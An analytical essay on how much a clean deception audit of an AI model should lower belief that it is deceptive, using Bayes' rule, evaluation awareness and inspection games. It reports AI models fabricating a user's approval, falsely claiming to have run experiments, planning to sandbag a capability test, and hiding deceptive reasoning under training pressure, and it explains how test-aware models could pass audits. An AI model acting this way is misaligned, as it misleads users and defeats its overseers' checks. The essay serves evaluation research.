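# How much a clean audit should lower belief that an AI system is deceptive

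## What a clean audit is and why a strategic subject complicates it

A deception audit examines an AI model for signs that it misleads the people who build, oversee or use it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, run these audits before they release a model, and some invite outside testers to run their own. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all tie decisions about release and safeguards to risk thresholds that rest partly on test results.

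An audit is clean, or gives a null result, when the auditors don't find the deception they looked for. This is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a deceptive model would probably have failed the same audit. That is much harder to check for a system that may behave well because someone is inspecting it than for worn brakes, which fail a test whether or not a mechanic is watching.

### What counts as deception

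Not every false statement is deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone else a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A model that gets a date wrong, or invents a reference to fill a gap in its knowledge, makes no such attempt.

Developers can measure factual error and dishonesty separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. To measure factual error, Anthropic asked the model questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up. To measure honesty, it used MASK, a set of prompts that press a model to contradict beliefs it has stated elsewhere. The model came close to Anthropic's best models on the factual questions but did worse than its recent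 predecessors on MASK. It was more willing to assert things it recognised as false, such as that the moon landing was fake, when instructed to and when it judged the harm to be low.

Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell whether a model instructed to play a deceiver is really deceiving. It may only be playing a part, without intending to make anyone believe anything, and they use an example from MASK to show the difficulty. They also sort deceptive behaviour by level, following work on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door and then runs out to play may have learned only that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think, and would act differently if that belief changed. Smith and colleagues want a detector for deception like the poker player's. To distinguish it from behaviour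 like the dog's, a researcher has to vary what the target of the deception appears to believe and see whether the behaviour changes.

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Smith and colleagues count it as a form of scheming, their word for strategic deception that subverts safety tests and controls. It needs separate treatment because it undermines a different kind of test, the dangerous-capability evaluation. IAPS describes these evaluations as treating the model as a test-taker and measuring, for example, how accurately it answers questions about making biological or chemical agents. A low score is reassuring, but a model can get one by sandbagging. Anthropic therefore looked for sandbagging separately, in 800 transcripts of capability tests. A second model graded each transcript, and none scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging.

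### What auditors do

Most of the work consists of simulated scenarios. For the September audit, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. In each session, one AI model, the investigator, tried to elicit bad behaviour from the model under study. The investigator could write the model's instructions, play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try a different approach. Another model, the judge, then scored the transcript on several dozen scales, including intentional deception of users, important omissions and false claims to have finished a task.

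Anthropic warns that the scores serve mainly to compare models and are hard to interpret in absolute terms. The audit therefore has no built-in pass mark, and anyone who calls it clean has to choose one. Anthropic also lists ways the method can miss problems. Flaws in a simulated computer can reveal to the model that it is being tested, very long sessions receive little coverage, and most of the conversations are in English.

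Auditors also review what a model does and writes outside the scenarios. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a reviewer, usually another model, can read that text alongside the actions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this as typical practice and warns that several properties that make it work are weakening.

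Anthropic reviewed its own staff's use of the new model in this way. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, the model worked around a restriction. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model passed the check by fabricating a quotation from the user. The review found no long-horizon strategic deception, and Anthropic judged that the model had been trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own. The review was clean if its target was long-horizon strategic deception, but not if its target was fabricated approvals.

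White-box methods read or alter a model's internal activity instead of only observing its outputs. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns the numbers inside a model at a given point in a text into an English description. In one coding session, a model that could not run any code told the user that one version of a program had won decisively in its runs. The tool's description of the model's state at those words was that the model had never run the experiment and was making up the story.

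That result is striking because it distinguishes a knowing fabrication from a mistake, which a transcript alone seldom does. The tool's reach in this audit was limited because Anthropic applied it to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, using an early snapshot of the model. This use can explain conduct that already looked wrong, but it adds little chance of catching a model whose transcripts all look innocent.

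### Reading a silent detector

An example without a strategic subject shows how to calculate how far a clean result should change someone's belief. A tenant smells something faintly burnt and puts the chance of a smouldering fire at 10%. This is the prior, the probability before the new evidence. The smoke detector then stays silent. The tenant can use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior, which is the probability of fire given that silence.

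The rule is simplest in odds. A 10% chance of fire means odds of 9 to 1 that there is none. Suppose this detector stays silent in 5% of real fires and goes off in 2% of comparable situations without a fire. Silence is then 0.98/0.05, or 19.6, times as likely without a fire as with one. This number is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives about 176 to 1, or a chance of fire of a little under 0.6%.

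The same three numbers describe an audit. The miss probability, $m$, is the probability that a deceptive subject passes. The false alarm probability, $f$, is the probability that an honest subject fails. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability that an honest subject passes divided by the probability that a deceptive one does, so that

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{clean})}{P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{clean})}=\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{deceptive})}\times\frac{1-f}{m}.$$

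How much a clean result should lower belief depends mostly on $m$. If the tenant's detector gave false alarms ten times as often, in 20% of cases, silence would still lower the chance of fire to 0.7%. If it hung behind a closed door and missed 60% of fires, silence would lower the chance only to about 6%. With a dead battery, the detector is silent whether or not there is a fire, so the ratio is 1 and the tenant's estimate should stay at 10%. Interpreting a clean audit therefore requires asking how probable the result would be if the subject were deceptive.

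### Subjects that respond to the test

The tenant can use the 5% figure from the manufacturer's trials because fires behave alike in trials and in flats. An auditor of an AI model may have no such figure, because a deceptive model could act to avoid detection.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be sound or misaligned (having aims its makers did not want). Suppose first that a misaligned assistant has a fixed 1% chance of inserting a vulnerability in each task. It would then pass all 1,000 tests with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so a clean run would lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to about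 1 in 23,000.

Now suppose instead that the assistant can tell test tasks from real ones and cares only about what happens after release. It writes secure code 1,000 times. The miss probability is 1, and the odds stay even. The company holds the same spotless record in both cases, and the record alone cannot tell it which case it is in. (The tests would still show what the assistant is able to do at a minimum, since a model cannot fake a skill it lacks.)

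A strategic subject is an inspected party that chooses its behaviour based on how and when others may inspect it, or acts as if it did. Kovařík and colleagues say that nothing in their argument requires the subject to have consciousness, desires or true understanding. Their standard example is the Volkswagen diesel car, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode, which made the test results worthless.

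Strategic behaviour can arise through planning, when a model works out that it is probably under test and acts accordingly, or through selection, without any planning. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, in which the researchers wanted to keep replication slow. They checked the organisms' replication rates during particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast except in those episodes. Any mutation that happened to slow an organism down during a check protected its descendants, and organisms that replicated fast between checks became more common. Farmers have similarly bred weeds that look like crops by pulling up the weeds that did not.

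Training an AI model is also a selection process. OpenAI reports that in o3 and its later models, reasoning about the model's own situation increased during training meant only to improve capabilities. Kovařík and colleagues describe a more direct case, in which OpenAI penalised a model for visibly deceptive reasoning and the model learned to hide the signs but kept the behaviour.

This complicates the ranking of deception from stick insect to poker player. Smith and colleagues set the lower levels aside partly because ordinary behavioural tests can measure such faults, and developers can then train them away. That reasoning works for flattery, which appears in tests as readily as elsewhere, but not for a reflex triggered by the absence of a test. A system may have such a reflex without modelling anyone's beliefs, and the reflex still raises the miss probability as surely as a bluff would.

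*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposes tests of two skills that scheming requires, working out one's own situation and reasoning about how to get around oversight. A model that fails them very likely could not scheme successfully. Failure is therefore good evidence against planned deception, provided the model has not sandbagged the tests. It is weaker evidence against deception produced by selection, since the digital organisms would have failed any test of reasoning.

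### Disposition and conduct

People use a clean audit to answer two questions that can have different answers: what the subject would do if it expected no consequences (its disposition), and what it actually does (its conduct).

Suppose a cashier would steal from the till if nobody could find out, but knows that the owner counts the money every evening. For a year, the till balances. That record is excellent evidence that the till will balance next month if the counting continues, but almost no evidence that the owner can safely stop counting, because an honest cashier would have produced the same record. Even the prediction about next month holds only while the cashier expects the money to be counted every evening. If the cashier discovers that the owner skips Sundays, the record no longer predicts whether the till will balance on Sundays.

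AI models already do something similar. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the written reasoning of Claude 3.7, an earlier Anthropic model, as it took a biology test under instructions stating that a high score would prevent its release. It planned to get some answers wrong, then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics and submitted correct ones. The answers on their own would have looked like simple honesty. Recognizing a test in this way is usually called evaluation awareness, and cheema (2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*) points out that it may be visible only in a model's internal activity. Its effects vary. peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) found that one model cheated far less when told it was in a benchmark, while Hsu and Arnesen (2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role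 of eval-awareness*) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

Which question matters depends on what the developer plans to do next. Evidence about how a model behaves under checking is of some use to a company that will go on checking everything the model does. A company that plans to give the model work nobody can check needs to know about the model's disposition, and on that question Anthropic itself concedes that a clever enough model could fool its assessment. The word "deceptive" in Bayes' rule therefore needs a fixed meaning before anyone estimates $m$. If the worry is disposition, $m$ is the probability that this audit would pass a model that would deceive its overseers if it expected to get away with it.

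## Turning a clean result into a change in belief

People usually state their beliefs as probabilities, so it helps to convert the odds formula. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability that the subject is deceptive. After a clean audit, that probability becomes

$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{\pi m}{\pi m+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the subject is deceptive and passes. The denominator adds the probability that it is honest and passes. This table gives the result for three priors, with the false alarm probability $f$ fixed at 5%.

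| Miss probability $m$ | Prior 5% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 11.6% | 34.5% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 19.1% | 48.6% |

Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is deceptive, and who trusts the audit to catch nine in ten deceptive systems, should lower that estimate to 2.6% after a clean result. If the audit catches only one in ten, they should lower it only to 19.1%.

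False alarms usually matter less, as in the smoke detector example, but they matter a great deal when honest subjects fail the audit almost as often as deceptive ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers red-team campaigns, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe go up by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and five independent failures of this kind multiply them by 7.6, still less than 9. Both campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models, so that rate alone doesn't determine how much a clean result should change belief.

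A clean result can even raise suspicion. Suppose honest models fail 5% of the time through carelessness, while deceptive models are careful enough never to fail an audit. A pass then raises a 20% prior probability of deception to 20.8%. But under these assumptions only honest models fail, so a failed audit would prove that the model is honest. Few auditors would accept that conclusion, so few can consistently treat a pass as evidence of deception.

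### Why many tests need not add up

Suppose an auditor has ten tests, each of which catches half of all deceptive subjects and never fails an honest one, and that the tests are independent, so a deceiver who passes one is no more likely to pass the next. The probability that a deceiver passes all ten is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Ten clean results would lower a 20% prior probability of deception to about 0.02%.

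Now suppose that a deceptive system has a 50% chance of being one that none of the ten tests would catch, perhaps because it recognises every one. Otherwise, the tests work as before. The probability that all ten miss a deceptive system is now $0.5+0.5\times0.5^{10}$, or just over 50%, so ten clean results lower the probability of deception from 20% to only 11.1%. Three clean results would have lowered it to 12.3%, so the last seven lower it by little more than one percentage point. A thousand more tests of the same kind would barely lower it further.

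The same reasoning gives a general ceiling. Let $u$ be the share of the prior probability of deception that lies on undetectable subjects, and let $m_c$ be the miss probability for the rest. Then

$$m=u+(1-u)\,m_c\ \ge\ u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{1-f}{m}\ \le\ \frac{1}{u}.$$

If a tenth of the deceivers an auditor has in mind could pass every test, clean results can improve the odds of honesty by at most a factor of ten. Lowering the probability of deception from 20% to 1% takes a factor of about 25, so anyone who does this based on an audit alone is assuming that at most about 4% of possible deceivers could pass every test in it. Repeating the same tests will not check that assumption. A different kind of test, such as one that reads the model's internal activity, can lower this share, $u$, if some of the deceivers who pass everything else would fail it.

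Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if models can adjust their behaviour to signs of evaluation, no finite set of behavioural tests can single out the aligned ones. Good behaviour shows only that a model belongs to a class that also includes models that comply only when tested. The theorem does not settle how much prior probability those other models deserve, which determines whether the ceiling is 2 or 200. Kaur derives a similar limit from information theory. If a model settles on a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, everything the auditors observe depends on that choice, and combining many observations cannot yield more information than the choice carries.

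Tests can also overlap in a less damaging way. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to pass or fail these prompts together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by $1+(k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

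Attacks that adapt to the model reduce the number of independent trials further. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. Anthropic's roughly 4,100 audit sessions weren't independent trials either, because many of them shared a scenario. An auditor can make up for this kind of overlap by running more tests, but that doesn't help against deceptive systems that pass every test.

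### Clumsy and capable deceivers

So far "deceptive" has covered all deceivers, but it helps to separate clumsy ones from capable ones. Suppose someone gives a model an 80% chance of being honest, a 15% chance of being a clumsy deceiver and a 5% chance of being a capable one. Suppose also that the audit catches every clumsy deceiver, misses every capable one and never fails an honest model.

| | Before the audit | After a clean audit | After a failed audit |
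|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 94.1% | 0% |
| Clumsy deceiver | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Capable deceiver | 5% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Any deceiver | 20% | 5.9% | 100% |

The clean result rules out the clumsy deceivers, so the remaining 85 percentage points of probability scale up to 100. The probability that the model is deceptive falls from 20% to 5.9%, but the probability that it is a capable deceiver rises from 5% to 5.9%. The probability that it is honest rises by the same factor, from 80% to 94.1%, so the odds of an honest model against a capable deceiver stay at 16 to 1.

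How a clean audit changes the expected harm from releasing the model depends on how much worse a capable deceiver is than a clumsy one. If the capable deceiver would do ten times as much harm, the expected harm falls. If it would do more than 17 times as much, the expected harm rises, even though deception as a whole has become much less likely. It rises because the person releasing the model has learned that if it does deceive, it is the kind that tests like these don't catch, not because the audit made the model more dangerous.

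This example helps settle a dispute about models that have the skills deception requires, such as an understanding of their own situation, but show no deception. Some people who study deceptive AI argue that auditors should worry about such models. Critics reply that these people would also count observed deception as evidence of deception, so every possible result would confirm their fear.

The critics are appealing to a theorem of probability that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before an audit, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the prior. In the example, an 85% chance of ending at 5.9% and a 15% chance of ending at 100% average to the prior of 20%. If a failure would raise the probability of deception, a pass must therefore lower it. Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake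 of treating opposite findings as evidence for the same conclusion with a priest's 1631 account of witch trials, in which a wicked life proved the accused guilty and so did a virtuous one, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous.

The critics are right about deception as a whole, but a clean audit can still raise the probability of capable deception. The row for the capable deceiver is also consistent with the theorem, because a failed audit would have reduced that probability to zero.

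When the worry arose also matters. Suppose someone puts the chance of deception at 1%, raises it to 20% on learning that the model has the relevant skills, and then sees a clean audit that lowers it to 5.9%. They end up more worried than when they started because the audit reversed most, but not all, of the increase that came from learning about the skills.

A more specific version of the argument is sounder. Suppose researchers test a series of models of increasing size for the skills that deception requires. Scores rise with size but drop for the largest model, which is surprising because larger models are usually more capable. If a model that lacked the skills would produce such a drop 5% of the time, and one hiding them 30% of the time, the drop multiplies the odds of concealment by six and raises a 5% suspicion to 24%. This reasoning is consistent with the theorem because a continued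 rise would have counted against concealment, though it would also have shown that the model was more skilled.

The researchers can then check by impairing the models slightly, because a model that was only just able to hide its skills may start to reveal them. But a model able to foresee this might let its scores level off instead of drop, which would look much less suspicious.

### Earl Warren and the missing sabotage

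The best-known case of treating a lack of evidence as a threat had terrible consequences. In February 1942, Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, testified to a congressional committee about the state's Japanese residents, roughly two-thirds of whom were American-born. The Los Angeles Times (2021) recounts that neither the FBI nor the military had found any evidence of sabotage. According to the hearing transcript, *National Defense Migration*, Warren called this absence "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". It convinced him that sabotage was coming and had been timed, as the attack on Pearl Harbor had been the previous December.

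Yudkowsky uses the testimony as an example of bad reasoning in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. A fifth column (a hidden group working for the enemy) might well hold back from sabotage for months, but months without sabotage would be even more likely if there were no fifth column. The lack of sabotage therefore had to lower the probability that one existed.

Some readers of that essay have defended Warren's logic, though not his conclusion, by distinguishing a disorganised fifth column, which would already have struck, from a disciplined one, which would wait. The transcript gives them some support. The committee's chairman suggested that saboteurs would be fools to reveal themselves so early. Warren agreed, and added that scattered sabotage would have made the authorities too alert for any serious attack to follow. He had also said that people were living in "a fool's paradise"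 if they assumed the enemy had no such plans.

Suppose Warren gave a 2% chance to there being no fifth column and split the rest evenly between a disorganised one and a disciplined one, and that a disorganised one had a 10% chance of staying quiet for so long. After the quiet months, the chance of a disciplined fifth column rises from 49% to 88%, while the chance of no fifth column rises only from 2% to 3.6%. Warren could have followed every rule of probability in this calculation, and it would still have misled him badly, because nearly all of his confidence that a fifth column existed came from the 2% he started with.

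His grounds for that figure were poor. He relied on what Axis powers had done in other countries and on maps of Japanese-owned land near factories and airfields. When questioned by a congressman, he conceded that the owners might simply have been shrewd investors. Congressmen repeated the argument about waiting saboteurs, which an official commission report on the National Park Service website traces largely to beliefs about Pearl Harbor. People who spoke up for Japanese Americans could not rebut those beliefs because they did not have the facts from Hawaii.

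Warren treated a second silence the same way. He had asked roughly 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about disloyalty. None had, which he found "almost unbelievable". But residents who knew of no disloyalty would have had nothing to report. He also told the committee that officials could not establish whether a Japanese American was loyal, so innocent people had no way to lower his suspicion.

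The government removed Japanese Americans from the coast and confined them. Warren later wrote that it had been "wrong to react so impulsively, without positive evidence of disloyalty" (quoted in the Virginia Quarterly Review).

Someone who thinks an AI model is deceptive in a way no audit would reveal is in a similar position. They may be right, but the clean audit cannot be their reason for thinking so. They need other grounds, such as how the developer trained the model, and should be able to say what finding would have made them less suspicious.

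### When absence of evidence is weak evidence

Taken literally, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" conflicts with the theorem about expected evidence. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober examined it using fossils. Suppose biologists want to know whether two groups of animals share an ancestor, and they have not found a fossil of any form intermediate between them. Few animals leave fossils, and people find only some of those, so biologists would be almost as likely to find no intermediate fossil if the form had existed as if it had not. The likelihood ratio is only slightly above 1. The missing fossil is evidence against a common ancestor, but it is so weak that the slogan is sound practical advice.

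Catching a deceptive model in an audit takes the same two steps. The model has to deceive someone during the audit, and the auditors have to notice. If a deceptive model would do so in 60% of audits like this one, and the auditors would notice half the time, the audit catches 30% of such models and misses 70%. Assuming no false alarms, a clean result then lowers a 20% prior probability of deception to 14.9%. If the auditors noticed every deception, it would fall to 9.1%. Lowering it further would require scenarios in which a deceptive model is more likely to deceive someone.

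### No failures in *n* trials

Auditors often report a clean result as a count, such as no failures in 1,000 trials. The rule of three turns that count into an upper limit on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If no events occur in $n$ cases and $n$ is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is about $3/n$.

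The derivation is short. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,000 clean trials the limit is about 0.3%. For 520 trials, the number of harmful requests in the widely used AdvBench set, it is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 requests.

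The same formula gives the miss probability for a model that misbehaves at a constant rate. In Kaur's calculations, a model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 59%, and at 0.01% it is 95%. A clean run on a benchmark of this size is therefore strong evidence against frequent misbehaviour. It favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3, which is too small to reassure anyone worried about a rare and catastrophic act.

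The limit means that a higher failure rate would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the limit. To get a probability for the rate itself, an auditor needs a prior, and different priors meant to express ignorance can give different answers. After 300 clean trials, the expected failure rate is 0.33% under a prior in which all rates are equally likely, and half that under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice.

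*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever relevant knowledge is available, and warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Suppose a developer has 3,000 clean trials of an old model and 300 of a new one. The upper limits on their failure rates are 0.1% and 1%. A manager who treats these limits as estimates will think the new model is ten times as dangerous, even though neither model has failed and the limits differ only because the old model had more trials.

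The rule's most demanding assumption is that the trials come from the same distribution as real use. A surgeon's past patients may resemble the next one closely enough, but prompts written for a safety test often don't resemble ordinary requests. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. (The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.) If failures are concentrated in situations that are very rare in the test but make up almost all of real use, a system can pass every trial and then fail nearly every time in use. Without some reason to think the two distributions are alike, no number of clean trials can establish an upper limit on the failure rate in use.

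One remedy is to test on realistic tasks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) does this for a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next task will reveal a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The method draws tasks at random from the expected pattern of use and computes an upper limit on this probability after each one. Unlike an ordinary confidence limit, this limit stays valid even if the developer keeps checking it and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough. The method also works for tasks drawn from a different distribution, provided the tester knows how the two distributions differ.

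That correction adjusts for a different mix of tasks, but not for a model that handles the same task differently once it recognises a test. A developer could replay real requests word for word, get 10,000 clean answers and compute a limit of 0.03%. If the model had noticed some sign that these were replays, the limit would apply only to its behaviour on replays. To apply it to real use, the developer needs a separate reason to believe that the model could not tell the difference, or would have behaved the same way if it could.

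## Predicting how a subject behaves when it expects inspection

If an auditor cannot assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, they need another way to estimate the miss probability. One option is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether a subject is following a rule that it might gain by breaking. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these games from quality control, where nobody is trying to hide the faults.

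The first inspection games came out of Cold War arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. He allowed for the possibility that the inspected side would tamper with whatever the inspector was about to sample. A few years later, Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can do better by announcing a plan in advance. After 1968, much of the work concerned the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. By the time Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) surveyed the field in *Inspection games*, it also covered accounting, insurance and pollution.

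### When violation stops paying

Suppose a subject gains $g$ from a violation that the inspector misses, loses $L$ if the inspector catches it, and gets nothing either way by complying. It knows that the inspector will look with probability $q$ and that an inspection detects a violation with probability $d$, but not whether an inspection is coming this time. Its expected gain from violating is

$$(1-qd)\,g-qd\,L,$$

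which falls to zero when the inspection probability reaches

$$q^*=\frac{g}{d\,(g+L)}.$$

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same threshold for a state under an arms treaty. The state complies if its chance of escaping detection is below $L/(g+L)$.

With $g=1$, $L=4$ and $d=0.8$, the threshold $q^*$ is 0.25. The table shows results below and above this threshold. It assumes a 20% prior probability that the subject is a would-be violator, meaning one that violates whenever it expects a net gain from doing so. It also assumes that any other subject always complies and that there are no false alarms.

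| Inspection probability | Expected gain from violating | What a would-be violator does | Its chance of a clean record | Probability of a would-be violator after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | violates | 100% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | violates | 92% | 18.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | violates | 84% | 17.4% |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | complies | 100% | 20% |

More inspection makes a clean record slightly better evidence of an honest disposition, until it reaches the threshold at which would-be violators comply. Above that threshold, a clean record is no evidence of disposition, because would-be violators have the same record as everyone else.

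Even below the threshold, one clean record is weak evidence. A would-be violator acts only if its chance of escaping is at least $L/(g+L)$, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is at most $1+g/L$. That bound is 1.25 here, and would be 1.01 if the penalty were 99 times the gain. Harsh penalties deter violations, but they also keep the inspector from learning which subjects would violate without them.

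Inspection game theory usually serves a different purpose from an AI audit. In *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), the ideal scheme is one that induces legal behaviour. A treaty inspector succeeds if the state complies, even if it would have preferred to break the treaty. A developer deciding whether to give a model unsupervised work also needs to know how the model would behave when it doesn't expect inspection.

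### What deterrence does to the evidence

Under deterrence, a clean record is strong evidence about the subject's conduct but no evidence about its disposition. The record is useful as evidence about conduct when the inspector is unsure whether the deterrent works. It adds nothing if the inspector already knows that $q$ is above the threshold, because that knowledge is enough to predict the conduct.

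Suppose a subject has an 80% chance of being honest, a 10% chance of being a would-be violator with $g=1$, and a 10% chance of being one with $g=3$. The inspector looks with probability 0.3 in each of twelve periods. This deters the violator with $g=1$ but not the one with $g=3$, whose threshold is 0.54. The undeterred violator violates every time and has only a 3.7% chance of a clean record. After twelve clean periods, the probability that the subject has been violating falls from 10% to 0.4%. The probability that it would violate if nobody were looking falls only from 20% to 11.5%, nearly all of which is the probability that it is the deterred violator. More clean periods would leave the odds of an honest subject against a deterred violator at 8 to 1.

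Detection rates that ignore deterrence can therefore mislead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the inspection game to a company that must protect personal data. An auditor who checks 8 of the company's 20 controls, and recognises a deficient one 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of catching a given deficiency in one audit. The chance rises to 68.6% over three annual audits if the company leaves the control deficient each year. On that assumption, three clean audits would lower a 20% suspicion to 7.3%. But if the penalty is four times what the company saves, a 32% risk is enough to make it repair the control. Three clean audits then leave the suspicion about its disposition at 20%.

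### Inspectors who respond to the subject

So far the inspection rate has been fixed, but inspectors make choices too. Suppose that inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and catching a violation raises it by 25. If the subject always complied, the inspector would do best never to inspect. The subject would then start to violate, the inspector would start inspecting again, and the subject would go back to complying, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

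The stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random and neither could do better by changing only its own probabilities. The inspector looks with probability 0.25, which leaves the subject indifferent between violating and complying. The subject violates with the probability $v$ that leaves the inspector indifferent between looking and not looking. This means $0.8\times25\times v=1$, so $v$ is 5%. A clean record lowers the probability of a violation from 5% to 4.0%.

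If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the inspector needs to look only 12.5% of the time, but the subject still violates 5% of the time, because $v$ depends only on the inspector's costs and benefits. A clean record then lowers the probability of a violation only to 4.5%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which sets up a similar game between an AI model that solves problems and another that audits it, reports the same effect, known as the paradox of penalties. A developer that responds to harsher penalties by auditing less may therefore get weaker evidence without any gain in honesty.

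Avenhaus applies the theory to Munich's public transport. The best inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the share of passengers who don't pay is the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.20 per check, inspectors would check 5% of passengers and 2% would not pay. A higher fine does reduce fare-dodging here, because the operator keeps the money, which gives it more reason to check. The theory also predicts that fines exactly cover the cost of inspection.

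In 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half of it, although the inspection rate was roughly what the theory recommends. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could reach them. This made the checks much less random for fare-dodgers than for ordinary passengers.

### Few inspections over many periods

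Dresher's game adds time. The inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the subject wants to violate once and can see each inspection as it happens. An inspection in the same period as the violation always catches the subject, which then loses 1, and the game ends. If the inspector misses the violation, the subject gains 1.

Let $W(n,s)$ be what a would-be violator can expect to gain with $n$ periods and $s$ inspections left. In each period, the outcomes for the subject are these:

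| | Subject complies now | Subject violates now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector looks | $W(n-1,s-1)$ | $-1$ |
| Inspector does not look | $W(n-1,s)$ | $1$ |

The definition is recursive, since each game depends on shorter ones. The recursion stops when there are no inspections left, so that the subject can violate freely and $W(n,0)=1$, or when there are enough for every remaining period, so that it complies and $W(n,s)=0$. In between, the inspector looks with the probability $p$ that makes the subject indifferent:

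$$p\,W(n-1,s-1)+(1-p)\,W(n-1,s)=1-2p.$$

Suppose there are two periods and one inspection. If the inspector looks in the first period, the subject can violate uninspected in the second, so $W(1,0)=1$. If not, the inspector will look in the second, so $W(1,1)=0$. The equation becomes $p=1-2p$, so the inspector looks in the first period with probability 1/3 and the subject's expected gain is 1/3. In equilibrium the subject violates in the first period with probability 1/3. Otherwise it waits, and violates in the second period only if the inspector has already used the inspection.

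The inspector catches this subject one time in nine. The subject complies throughout in four cases in nine, and in the other four it commits a violation without being caught. It therefore ends with a clean record eight times in nine, and half of those clean records hide a violation. Inspections detect every violation that happens while they are under way, so the subject escapes detection only by choosing a time when no inspection is taking place.

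For longer games, von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives an explicit solution, which for these payoffs is

$$W(n,s)=\binom{n-1}{s}\Big/\sum_{i=0}^{s}\binom{n}{i}.$$

With twelve periods and one inspection, the subject can expect to gain 0.85, and with six inspections still 0.18.

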